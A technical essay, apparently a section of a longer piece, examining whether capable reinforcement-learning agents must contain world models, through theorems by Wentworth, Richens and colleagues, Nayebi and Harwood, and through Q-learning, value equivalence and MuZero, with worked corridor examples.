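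Removing the assumptions one at a time shows what each contributes. If the agent can consult the original readings when the price arrives, it needs no memory of its own and can play perfectly using a table with 8 × 3 = 24 entries. If the price is always 0.50, the agent can remember just "buy" or "decline", and we can no longer tell from its memory whether the probability was 0.80 or 0.985. If memory use is unrestricted, the agent can store all three readings in order and use the 24-entry table. We could compute the posterior from the stored readings, but the agent would not have reduced them to the posterior.

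So the memory must hold the information because the games vary, and since it must also be minimal, it can't be a table keyed on the raw data. Both conclusions depend on the bottleneck, because without it there would be no memory for the theorem to apply to.

None of these assumptions rules out tables elsewhere in the agent. One table with 8 entries could turn the readings into one of four labels, and another with 4 × 3 = 12 entries could turn the label and the price into an action. The second table fails the row test for the original readings, but the agent still consists only of stored answers. With 20 readings there would be 21 posteriors and 1,048,576 sequences. The memory could then be tiny even if the table that fills it had a row for every sequence, because Wentworth's condition limits what passes through M but not the size of the mechanisms that write to M and read from it.

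Tighter limits on memory would shrink that table. If the agent had to compress its memory after every reading, it could keep just the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" ones, which is enough to determine the posterior. Before the last of the 20 readings this difference lies between −19 and 19, so a table of 39 × 2 = 78 entries could update it. The running difference gives the agent much of what the mechanism sense requires, even though the agent updates it with a lookup table.

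The definition of S determines what the posterior covers. In the example, S is only the parcel's location, so the memory contains nothing about how the world changes or what actions do. If S included the unknown effects of the agent's actions, and the games depended on them, the memory would have to contain information about the transition function too.

The argument also requires the agent to act optimally. If the three prices are equally common, an agent that remembers only whether most readings were "left" still earns about 93% of the best possible payoff, even though it has merged four posteriors into two. Trained agents are rarely optimal, so a theorem about them has to cover suboptimal agents, as the one by Richens and colleagues does.

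## Theorems that recover a world model from a policy

Wentworth's argument assumes a limit on what the agent can remember. Richens and colleagues put no limit on the agent's internals and instead require it to do well on a large family of goals, including long ones. An outsider who knows that the agent does this, and who can ask what it would do for any goal, can work out how likely each action is to lead to each state. This procedure computes a world model from the agent's policy and goals, whereas planning computes a policy from a world model and a goal.

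The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and never randomises. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate must be at most δ on every goal up to a given depth.

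### How an either-or goal reveals a probability

Take the robot on the slippery floor, which lands in cell 4 with probability 0.9 when it tries to step right from cell 3. An outsider who doesn't know this number picks a whole number k from 0 to 10 and gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Step right now. Then make ten attempts to step right from cell 3, and land in cell 4 at most k times.
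- Step left now. Then make the same ten attempts, and land in cell 4 more than k times.

The opening step only commits the robot to one of the two options. The robot can always return to cell 3 for the next attempt, so its success depends only on how many of the ten attempts end in cell 4. This number, X, behaves like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

For k = 8, the probability of landing in cell 4 at most eight times is 0.26, so an optimal robot opens with a step to the left. For k = 9, the probability of at most nine landings is 0.65, so it opens with a step to the right. The outsider sees "left" for every k from 0 to 8, and "right" for 9 and 10. The switch comes at the median of X, which is 9, and dividing that by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.9. The estimate is exact by luck, because ten attempts can only give multiples of 0.1. Repeating the procedure for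 every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

### The error bound

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be. If the robot commits to "at most k", the probability of that outcome must be at least (1 − δ) times the probability of "more than k", and the reverse holds if it commits to "more than k". With δ = 0.7, the robot may already step right at k = 8, because 0.26 is more than 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.22. It may also still step left at k = 9, because 0.35 is more than 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.20. The outsider's estimate can then be anything from 0.8 to 1.

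In general, let P be the true probability, N the number of attempts and k* the value at which the agent switches. The two conditions on the agent's choices imply that X ≤ k* and X ≥ k* both have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then puts k* within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the average number of successes, NP. Dividing by N gives the error in the estimate k*/N. A goal with N attempts has a depth of n = 2N + 1, since the opening step is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. Writing P̂ for the estimate, the result is

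|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound is loosest at P = 0.5. At that value, with δ = 0.04, it is about 0.10 for goals of depth 50 (√(0.5/(49 × 0.96))) and about 0.02 for goals of depth 1,000 (√(0.5/(999 × 0.96))).

Depth matters more than reliability, because for any fixed δ below 1 the error shrinks to zero as the goals get longer. Even for an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9), the error is at most 0.07 at depth 1,000. But for rare events, a small absolute error can be large relative to the probability being estimated. Suppose a step sends the robot two cells ahead 1% of the time. In 68 attempts, the most likely outcome is that this never happens, so even an optimal agent doesn't need to distinguish it from an impossible event at that depth. The agent always bets on "at most 0", and the outsider estimates the probability as zero.

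An agent could randomise to hide what it knows, or to get by without knowing it. If it tossed a coin for its opening step, it would achieve any of these either-or goals with probability 0.5, which is at least half the best possible chance. Its failure rate δ on them would be at most 0.5, and its choices would reveal nothing about what it knows. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes proves that a world model can still be recovered from an agent that randomises when δ is below 0.5. He also shows that the agent needs to be competent only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences of sub-goals, a much smaller set than all goals of a given depth.

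### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They estimated the transition function with a simpler version of the procedure, which identifies when an agent switches between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. The table gives the average error for three amounts of experience.

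| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduce the error up to a point, after which it stays level. The remaining error probably comes from the agents themselves. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and a true probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

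Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so none met the theorem's premise. The procedure still worked because their average failure rate was low. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are rarely competent at everything.

However, the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with that estimate, although the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent is already using. It does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

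### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that a world model cannot be recovered from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Their second theorem considers an agent that chooses optimally whenever the goal is to be in a given set of states after its next action. Knowing such an agent's policy does not narrow the possible values of any single transition probability.

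The proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. So for any policy the outsider observes, and any value between 0 and 1 of a given transition probability, there is a world in which that policy is optimal and the probability has that value.

The outsider can still learn comparisons from the agent's choices. If the robot steps right when its only goal is to be in cell 4 next, then stepping right must lead there at least as often as stepping left. The agent needs only this ranking to do well. The either-or goals require more because the agent must compare the number of successes with a threshold k, which the outsider can vary.

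### A table that meets the premise

The first theorem uses only the agent's answers, so it also applies to a lookup table. A table for the slippery floor would have a row for every either-or goal. The rows about stepping right from cell 3, sorted by k, would contain "left" nine times and then "right" twice, and the place where they change gives the probability 0.9. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With ten attempts for each, a table would need 22,000 rows for the opening steps alone. An outsider could compute a rough version of the whole transition function from those rows, so the table contains a world model in the information sense.

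But no row contains the number 0.9. The outsider has to compare the answers to several goals to find it, whereas choosing an action requires reading only one row. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable network must encode a world model in its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input, because these determine its policy. Their argument supports this only for the combined activations across many goals. For any one input, the activations need only determine one action, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a researcher would find the transition probabilities there.

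The paper suggests that an implicit world model could help an agent succeed at tasks it never trained on. The table's 22,000 rows may contain enough information to plan for a new goal, but the table has no row for that goal and can't do the planning itself. Someone would have to extract the transition function and give it to a separate planner.

This affects how we should read the paper's claim that there is "no model-free path to general agents". The paper argues that nobody can train an agent to generalise to long tasks without the agent learning a world model, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The claim is consistent with the paper's caveat that the agent may not use the model its policy encodes, as long as "learning a world model" means acquiring a policy from which someone could compute one. The theorem allows agents that have no separate component for making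 predictions, and the paper even proposes extracting world models from them to make them safer. The theorem also allows training methods such as Q-learning, which can fill in a table by trial and error without estimating transition probabilities.

The theorem does rule out competence without information about the transition probabilities. If the probabilities in some domain are too hard to learn from the available experience, no design, whether a lookup table or a planner, can make an agent reliable on long either-or goals there, because the probabilities could be recovered from a reliable agent's policy.

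The paper also describes a variant that recovers the agent's own beliefs, which may be false. This variant assumes that the agent performs well according to its own world model, rather than in the real environment. It can't be used against the lookup table objection, because it already assumes that the agent has a world model.

### How much one policy reveals

The either-or goals are unusual, and succeeding at them is close to answering questions about individual probabilities. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, call this class of goals unnatural and study an agent with a single, more conventional goal. The agent maximises its total or average reward over time, where each state has a reward and at least two states have different rewards. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would also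 reveal a world model, but an agent with a single goal gives the outsider far less evidence.

Here n is the number of states and m the number of actions. The policy assigns one action to each state, so it is a table with n entries, and there are mⁿ possible tables. The outsider initially treats all transition functions as equally likely. Harwood and colleagues prove that learning which policy is optimal then gives the outsider exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

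The proof uses two facts. First, almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy, because a tie would require an exact coincidence between probabilities. Second, every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. For example, suppose there are two states and two buttons, A and B, and the best policy in some environment is to press A in both states. If we swap what the buttons do in state 2, the best policy becomes "A in state 1, B in state 2". This swap pairs every environment that favours one policy with an equally likely environment that favours the other. Each of the four policies is therefore optimal in a quarter of all environments, so learning which one is optimal gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

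For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. This is also the size of the table, which has 20 entries, each a choice among five actions. Everything in the table is relevant to the world, so the table does hold information about its environment.

The policy holds far too little information to simulate the environment, though. The environment has nm(n − 1) = 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action has 20 possible next states, and the last of their probabilities follows from the other 19. The policy supplies about one-fortieth of a bit for each parameter.

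The result also holds for an agent that maximises its reward over a single step, provided that it could start in any state. This is compatible with the theorem about agents that look one step ahead, because Richens and colleagues ask which values of a probability the policy rules out with certainty, while Harwood and colleagues ask how much the policy changes the outsider's expectations. For example, learning that "right" is the better action makes high values of P(4 | 3, right) more likely without ruling out low ones.

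### When no rule is shorter than the table

Every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, which also matters for attempts to exclude tables because of their size. The argument below is an inference from the theorem, and Harwood and colleagues do not make it themselves.

If all mⁿ policies are equally likely to be optimal, no code can describe the optimal one in fewer than n log₂ m bits on average. Shortening one description lengthens others. With four equally likely policies, giving one a 1-bit code means the others need 2, 3 and 3 bits, for an average of 2.25 bits instead of 2. A plain table achieves the minimum, apart from rounding, so under this uniform prior neither a rule nor a planner with a built-in world model can be shorter than the table on average.

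Altair's proposal to exclude tables by limiting description length would therefore fail in such a world if the agent needs only the present state. Altair aimed the proposal at tables keyed on the whole history, which have many more rows, and this conclusion does not apply to them. Any argument that a compact agent must have found something better than a table needs the premise that the world is structured.

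Harwood and colleagues' result also helps us say what kind of structure this must be. It holds for every prior that stays the same when we relabel the actions separately in each state, and a world can be orderly in other ways and still have this symmetry.

The corridor shows the difference. Suppose it has a hundred cells and a reward in the last one. The agent has two buttons, one for each direction, and pressing "right" in the last cell keeps it there. If each button has the same effect everywhere, the optimal policy is to press the same button in every cell. An outsider who knows the layout, but not which button means "right", learns one bit from the policy, and a one-line rule can replace the table. Now suppose a separate fair coin toss for each cell decides which button means "right" there. The cells are still in a row, but the optimal policy now depends on a hundred independent coin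 tosses, so no rule is shorter than the table on average.

For priors without the symmetry, n log₂ m is only an upper limit. The policy's information about the environment then equals the entropy of the optimal policy, which is also the limit on how far a code can compress it. Structure therefore reduces both the information and the minimum compressed length. The one-line rule for the corridor is short because the layout is already known, and for the same reason the outsider learns very little from it.

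These results concern optimal policies that don't randomise and have no memory. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent implements its policy.

### Bets and memory

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings may need to remember what it saw earlier. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves necessity theorems for this case. The theorems assume that the agent's regret is low on average over a range of tasks, and they allow the agent to randomise.

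In each task, the agent bets on whether a specified sequence of future actions will produce a specified result. The tasks must include confident bets both for and against the result. Otherwise an agent that always gave the same answer could do well, which is the problem that constant policies cause for the good regulator theorem.

A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent should consider the result more likely than not. Nayebi shows that the same bets can be best in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the probabilities, an outsider can let the agent choose between betting on the result and playing a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers betting on the result to a 65% lottery, but not to a 75% lottery, shows that the probability lies between 0.65 and 0.75. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the root-mean-square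 error is at most 0.05.

Nayebi also proves a version of Richens and colleagues' result that assumes only low average regret, which helps to explain why their experiment succeeded with agents that failed completely on some goals. With this weaker assumption, however, part of the error bound is proportional to the average regret, and longer goals do not reduce that part.

The memory theorem concerns pairs of histories that end with the same observation but require opposite bets. In the earlier corridor example, the parcel is at one end and the detector is right 80% of the time. The agent has to bet on whether it would find the parcel by walking to the left end. The probability that the parcel is on the left is 0.8 after the readings "left, right, left" and 0.2 after "right, right, left".

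If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way, or with the same odds, after both. A wrong bet wins 20% of the time and a right one 80%, so betting wrongly means a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. However the agent bets, its average regret over the two histories is half of this, or 0.375. In the general theorem, each result has a probability of at least 0.5 + γ after one history and at most 0.5 − γ after the other. If q is the share of cases in which the agent's memory fails to distinguish such a pair, then

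average regret ≥ (q/2) × 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

In the example, γ = 0.3 and q = 1, so the formula gives 0.375. It also limits how often a competent agent can confuse such histories. An agent with an average regret of 0.1 can confuse them in at most 27% of cases.

The theorem thus sets a minimum on what the agent must remember, but no maximum. A lookup table indexed by the whole history satisfies it trivially. Such a table has a separate entry for each history, so q is zero and the formula requires only that regret be at least zero. The table needs no summary of the evidence or estimate of where the parcel is.

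A further result by Nayebi does exclude this table. It assumes that the agent's memory is minimal, meaning that it makes only distinctions that change a confident bet. As in Wentworth's theorem, a minimal memory can't keep the order of the readings, but the table keeps it. Any two agents with minimal memories and negligible regret on the same tasks must also have matching memory states, apart from their labels.

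But minimality can remove more than the table. If the agent only ever faces one bet, a minimal memory stores the answer without the probability, as in the example where the price of the parcel ticket was always 0.50. Minimality is also a separate assumption about the agent, because low regret does not imply it.

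## Reinforcement learning that reaches optimal behaviour without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is a practical reinforcement learning procedure for filling in a lookup table that ends up optimal. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that it converges to optimal behaviour without requiring agents "to build maps of the domains".

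### How Q-learning fills in a table

The agent keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. It estimates the total future reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

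Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

The term in brackets is a new estimate, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old entry moves towards the new estimate. The agent uses s′ once and then discards it, so it never records how often an action leads to a given state. To act, it takes the action with the highest entry for its current state.

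Watkins and Dayan prove that the entries converge to the optimal values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.
- The rewards are bounded, and the table has a separate entry for every state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
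- For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

Setting α = 1/(i + 1) for the i-th update of an entry meets the last condition and keeps the rate below 1, as the theorem requires. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the agent can correct any initial error, while the squares have a finite sum, so random fluctuations die out. Infinite exploration is a strong requirement, but Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less when outcomes involve chance.

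In the five-cell corridor, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 5, where the episode ends, and let γ = 0.9. Stepping left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. The table converges to these values:

| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

Because nothing here is random, the agent can overwrite old entries (α = 1). If all entries start at zero and the agent repeatedly walks from cell 1 to cell 5, the first walk sets the value of "right" in cell 4 to 1. The second sets it to 0.9 in cell 3, and two more walks fill in the values for cells 2 and 1.

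The proof uses a model even though the agent does not. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order. They define an artificial world whose transitions come from drawing cards, with the learning rates determining which card is used. The agent's current entries are exactly the optimal values for this artificial world, and as the stack grows, its transition probabilities approach the real ones. The training history therefore contains a transition model, which the agent has discarded. If the agent kept the cards and reused them endlessly, it would calculate the best actions for the sample of the world it had seen, as a model-based agent does. Watkins and Dayan conclude that model-free and model-based learning lie on a continuum.

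### Moving the reward

Suppose the reward moves to cell 1, where the episode now ends, and entering cell 5 earns nothing. "Right" still has the higher entry in every row. Each entry mixes information about where the reward was with information about what the actions do, and the agent cannot separate the two, so telling it about the change would not help.

The agent has to relearn by walking. Suppose it starts in cell 3, always takes the action with the highest entry, chooses "left" in a tie, and overwrites old entries. The two entries for cell 5 start at zero. The agent walks to cell 5, finds no reward, and goes back and forth while the old values decrease. It reaches cell 1 after ten steps, although two would have been enough. A second attempt from cell 3 takes four steps, and a third takes two.

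An agent with a transition model stores the effects of its actions separately from the reward. Once it knows where the reward is, it can calculate values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for moving left from cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 before it takes a step. If nobody tells it about the change, it has to find the reward first, but it can then replan for every cell after a single visit.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, falls between these two designs. For each state and action, the agent stores how often it expects to enter every other state if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy, with later visits discounted. It can learn these numbers with updates like those of Q-learning, treating each visit to a given state as a reward. To calculate an action's value, the agent multiplies each state's expected discounted visits by the reward for entering it, then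 adds the results.

Suppose the agent's usual policy in the corridor is to go right. For stepping left from cell 3, it stores 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 4 and 0.729 for cell 5. Multiplying the number for cell 5 by the reward of 1 there gives 0.729, as in the Q-table. If the reward moves to cell 1, the agent can recalculate all its values at once, but the new values are still based on going right after the first step. Stepping left from cell 2 is now worth 1, but both actions in cells 3 and 4 are worth zero because the old policy never continues left to cell 1.

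| What the agent stores | Choice in cell 2 | Choice in cells 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | right | right |
| Successor representation | left | no preference |
| Transition function | left | left |

The table shows the choices each agent makes after learning of the new reward but before taking another step. To choose correctly in cells 3 and 4, the agent with the successor representation must update its expected visits for a policy that goes left.

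### What an outsider can learn from the values

The Q-table fails the changed-reward test, but it can contain a complete world model in the information sense. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover transitions from an agent's action values when the reward function and discount factor are known.

A state's arrival value is defined here as the reward for entering it plus γ times the value of its best action. In a deterministic world, Q(s, a) equals the arrival value of the state that the action leads to. In the original corridor, with the reward in cell 5, the arrival values of cells 1 to 5 are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The entry for "right" in cell 3 is 0.9, which matches only cell 4, so that action must lead to cell 4. The entry for "left" is 0.729, which matches only cell 2. An outsider can recover all eight transitions this way.

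Letcher and colleagues prove that one generic goal is enough to recover the transitions of any finite, deterministic world. They also recovered the transitions of a deterministic four-room maze almost perfectly from an agent trained on a single goal. The method needs the numbers in the table, because a table that listed only the best action would have "right" in every row, and the outsider would have nothing to match.

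When moves have random outcomes, a table learned for one goal doesn't give an outsider enough information to work out the transition probabilities. In a five-cell corridor with a slippery floor, each entry is an average of the values of arriving in each of the five cells, weighted by unknown probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the outsider has one equation for four unknowns. More goals supply more equations, as in the theorems about agents with many goals.

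Even in a deterministic environment, the method fails if two states have the same arrival value. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze where some states are equally far from the goal, so the values do not determine which of them an action leads to. An agent planning for that goal may not need to know which state it will reach.

### Value equivalence

Model-based agents usually learn to predict the next state as accurately as possible. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn only what its planning will use. Their definition relies on the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to each state, it calculates

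T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here A is the action chosen by π, S′ is the next state and E is the average over both. A model supplies the rewards and transition probabilities needed for this calculation. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

Put a reward of 1 in the middle cell of the five-cell corridor, and let the episode end there. The optimal values are 1 for cells 2 and 4, and 0.9 for cells 1 and 5. Now compare the true model with one that swaps two transitions:

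| Step | True model | Swapped model | One-step value in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 2 | cell 1 | cell 5 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Right from cell 4 | cell 5 | cell 1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

The swapped model is wrong about where two of the steps lead, but the two models are otherwise identical. They are value equivalent for all policies and the optimal value function, and planning with either one leads the agent to the middle by the shortest route.

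Using a second value function alongside V can expose the error. An agent that always steps right reaches the reward from cell 1 but not from cell 5, so this policy's value function is 0.9 at cell 1 and 0 at cell 5. Looking ahead with that function gives a step left from cell 2 a value of 0.81 under the true model and 0 under the swapped model.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions never enlarges the set of equivalent models. With all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. They also show that if the rewards are known, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set with at most S(SA − mk) dimensions, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, a model starts with 1,900 free parameters. If five policies each always take a different action, combining them with ten functions leaves at most 1,000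 dimensions, and combining them with twenty leaves none.

The experiments tested whether this freedom helps an agent with limited capacity. The agents collected data by acting at random, learned models of restricted complexity and planned with them. In a four-room maze and a game of catching a falling object, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the restriction was tight. The advantage also appeared in a pole-balancing task with neural networks.

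*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the arbitrary functions. It defines a model as properly value equivalent for a set of policies if, from every state, the model gives each of those policies the same value as the real environment does. Several models can meet this definition even when the set contains all policies. For example, suppose an environment has two pits that the agent can never leave and where it never receives any reward. A model that predicts the wrong pit still gives every policy the right value.

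Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. In a four-room maze, one model that gave the right values for all policies included many diagonal moves that the maze did not allow. They also argue that, without further information, no deterministic policy can safely be left out, because it might be the only optimal one and the model could then undervalue it.

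### MuZero

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed at DeepMind. It learns three connected functions:

- The representation function turns past observations, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
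- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a value and a probability for each possible action.

To choose a move, MuZero applies the dynamics function repeatedly to search possible sequences of actions, spending more time on the ones that look promising. During training, it starts from a real position and follows the next five actions it took. It compares its predicted rewards with the real ones, its predicted values with later results, and its action probabilities with those its search produced. Training does not compare the hidden state with the next observation or require it to match the true state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the transition function as having "no explicit target".

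MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, although AlphaZero searched using the exact rules and MuZero had to learn its own model of the dynamics. On 57 Atari video games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time. MuZero therefore shows that a system can plan very well without learning to predict what it will see next.

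The theory of value equivalence explains only part of this success. Grimm and colleagues (2021) show that, under a smoothness assumption, a simplified version of MuZero's training loss limits the model's error in proper value equivalence. But this result covers only the policy MuZero is following, while their guarantee of optimal planning requires this equivalence for all deterministic policies. When they added a training term for the values of past policies, MuZero's Atari scores improved modestly.

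MuZero's value loss may also have the wrong minimum when outcomes are random. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that the value function that minimises this loss can differ from the one the Bellman operator would produce, even when the model uses the true transition probabilities.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how close trained models come to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on pole balancing, 30 on a lunar landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all in deterministic versions. The models predicted rewards over one or two steps almost perfectly, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even for the policy that had collected the training data. Errors were larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to take. In two of the tasks, models from early in training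 were also very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

He and colleagues then let the agents search without guidance from their learned action probabilities. Planning with the learned model failed completely in lunar landing and Breakout, although the same search worked with a perfect simulator. They attribute the failure to the loss of the action probabilities, which normally keep the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is accurate. They suggest the model may help MuZero mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies, and only to a limited extent by letting it discover new plans.

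### What "necessary" can mean

Q-learning refutes the claim that optimal behaviour on a fixed task requires a world model in the mechanism sense. Value equivalence also weakens the narrower claim that an agent needs such a model if it plans, because the model has to be right only about the values that planning uses. Whether a world model is necessary therefore depends on which policies and rewards are considered.

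The swapped corridor model shows why the qualification matters. It is sufficient for reaching the middle. But suppose the reward moves to cell 5 and the agent starts in cell 2. In the model, a step left from there leads to cell 5, so the agent steps left and arrives in cell 1. It then plans to return to cell 2 and step left again, and so moves back and forth forever. The agent replans immediately, as a model-based agent should, but it fails the changed-reward test because its model was correct only for the old task.

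*VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded data, treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for reaching it. Cells 2 and 4 are equivalent when the goal is the middle cell but not when it is cell 5. The model is easier to learn because more predictions are acceptable, but it leaves out distinctions that another goal may require.

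Predicting states accurately is not always the safer choice. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) examines world models written as computer code and checked against sample transitions before an agent plans with them. One such model matched the real environment to within 10⁻⁹ at every point checked, but an agent planning with it earned almost none of the available reward because the code lacked a rule that the samples never triggered. Similarly, a model of the hundred-cell corridor could be correct for every cell that a tester visited but omit the one door that leads to the reward.

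MuZero is a borderline case of a world model in the mechanism sense. Unlike a Q-table, it has internal states, updates them for each possible action and uses them to choose what to do. But its training never requires these states to represent states of the world. They may do so anyway if this is the easiest way to predict rewards and values, and the value equivalence theorems do not show whether they do in a trained network.

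### How much experience each approach needs

Even if a model is unnecessary in principle, an agent without one might need far too much experience to learn. Researchers measure this by sample complexity, the number of steps or examples a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

Model-free learning does well in small finite worlds. In 2006 Alexander Strehl and colleagues proved that a variant called delayed Q-learning acts nearly optimally on all but roughly SA steps, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the discount and the required accuracy. The best bounds for model-based methods at the time grew as S²A. With 20 states and 5 actions, SA is 100 and S²A is 2,000. In 2010 István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári showed that the bound for a model-based method could also grow in proportion to S, so the apparent advantage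 came from the analysis and the particular algorithms.

Ordinary Q-learning still needs more samples than model-based planning when rewards lie far in the future. Gen Li and colleagues showed in 2021 that, when the learner can sample any state and action at will, the number of samples Q-learning needs grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor. Model-based planning achieves the best possible rate, 1/(1 − γ)³. For γ = 0.9 these expressions are 10,000 and 1,000. But a modified Q-learning method that reduces random variation in the updates also achieves the better rate, so the lack of a model does not explain the gap.

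Much larger gaps appear when the world has structure that a model can exploit. *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* (2018) presents exponential improvements over model-free approaches in "factored" environments, where a state consists of several variables and each depends on only a few others. Suppose there are 30 switches, and each switch's next position depends only on its current position and the agent's action. A Q-table needs a row for each of the 2³⁰ states, or about a billion rows. A model that treats the switches separately needs only two probabilities per switch, or 60 numbers per action.

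The separation depends on the definition of model-free. The lower bound covers methods that receive information about a state only through the values that a set of candidate functions assigns to it, so it does not cover every agent without an explicit transition model. The model-based learner also starts with an advantage, because it is given the information that the environment is factored.

An agent with a model can also learn efficiently without training the model to predict states. In value-targeted regression, which Alex Ayoub and colleagues proposed in 2020, the agent fits its model to the values of the states that follow. According to the economics survey, this method learns at the same rate as established methods under standard assumptions.

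Experiments with MuZero also favour learning with a model, though they compare whole systems. Trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, a version designed to reuse old data reached a median of 731% of the human score, compared with 431% for LASER, the best model-free agent in the comparison. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, the agent learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not isolate the effect of having a model.

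These results support a practical version of the necessity claim. An agent that learns a separate value for every state may never become competent in a structured world if its experience is limited. But the results concern how an agent learns, not what it contains after training.

### What a fixed task leaves open

On a task that never changes, a converged Q-table performs as well as a planner with a perfect model. Moving the reward separates them in the corridor, but an agent trained with the reward in each of the five cells could fill in the full corridor table, with a column for every goal. It could then respond to an announced move immediately by reading a different column. The test therefore distinguishes a table from a planner only if the table has no entries for the new reward.

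Convergence to an optimal table is also weak evidence about neural networks trained by Q-learning. The proof requires a separate entry for each state and action, and Watkins showed in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations. A network uses the same weights for many states, so an update for one state can change the values of others. This removes the guarantee, but it allows experience in one state to improve decisions in states the agent has never visited, which is impossible with a table.

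## How large a table must be and how much a network can store

A converged Q-table and a planner can choose the same actions, so we may not be able to tell them apart by watching them act, though we might if we also know their size. A table needs a row for each input, while a rule stays the same length however many inputs it handles. If a program answers more inputs correctly than a table of its size could list, it can't be a table. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood calculates how many inputs a program must answer correctly to rule out a table.

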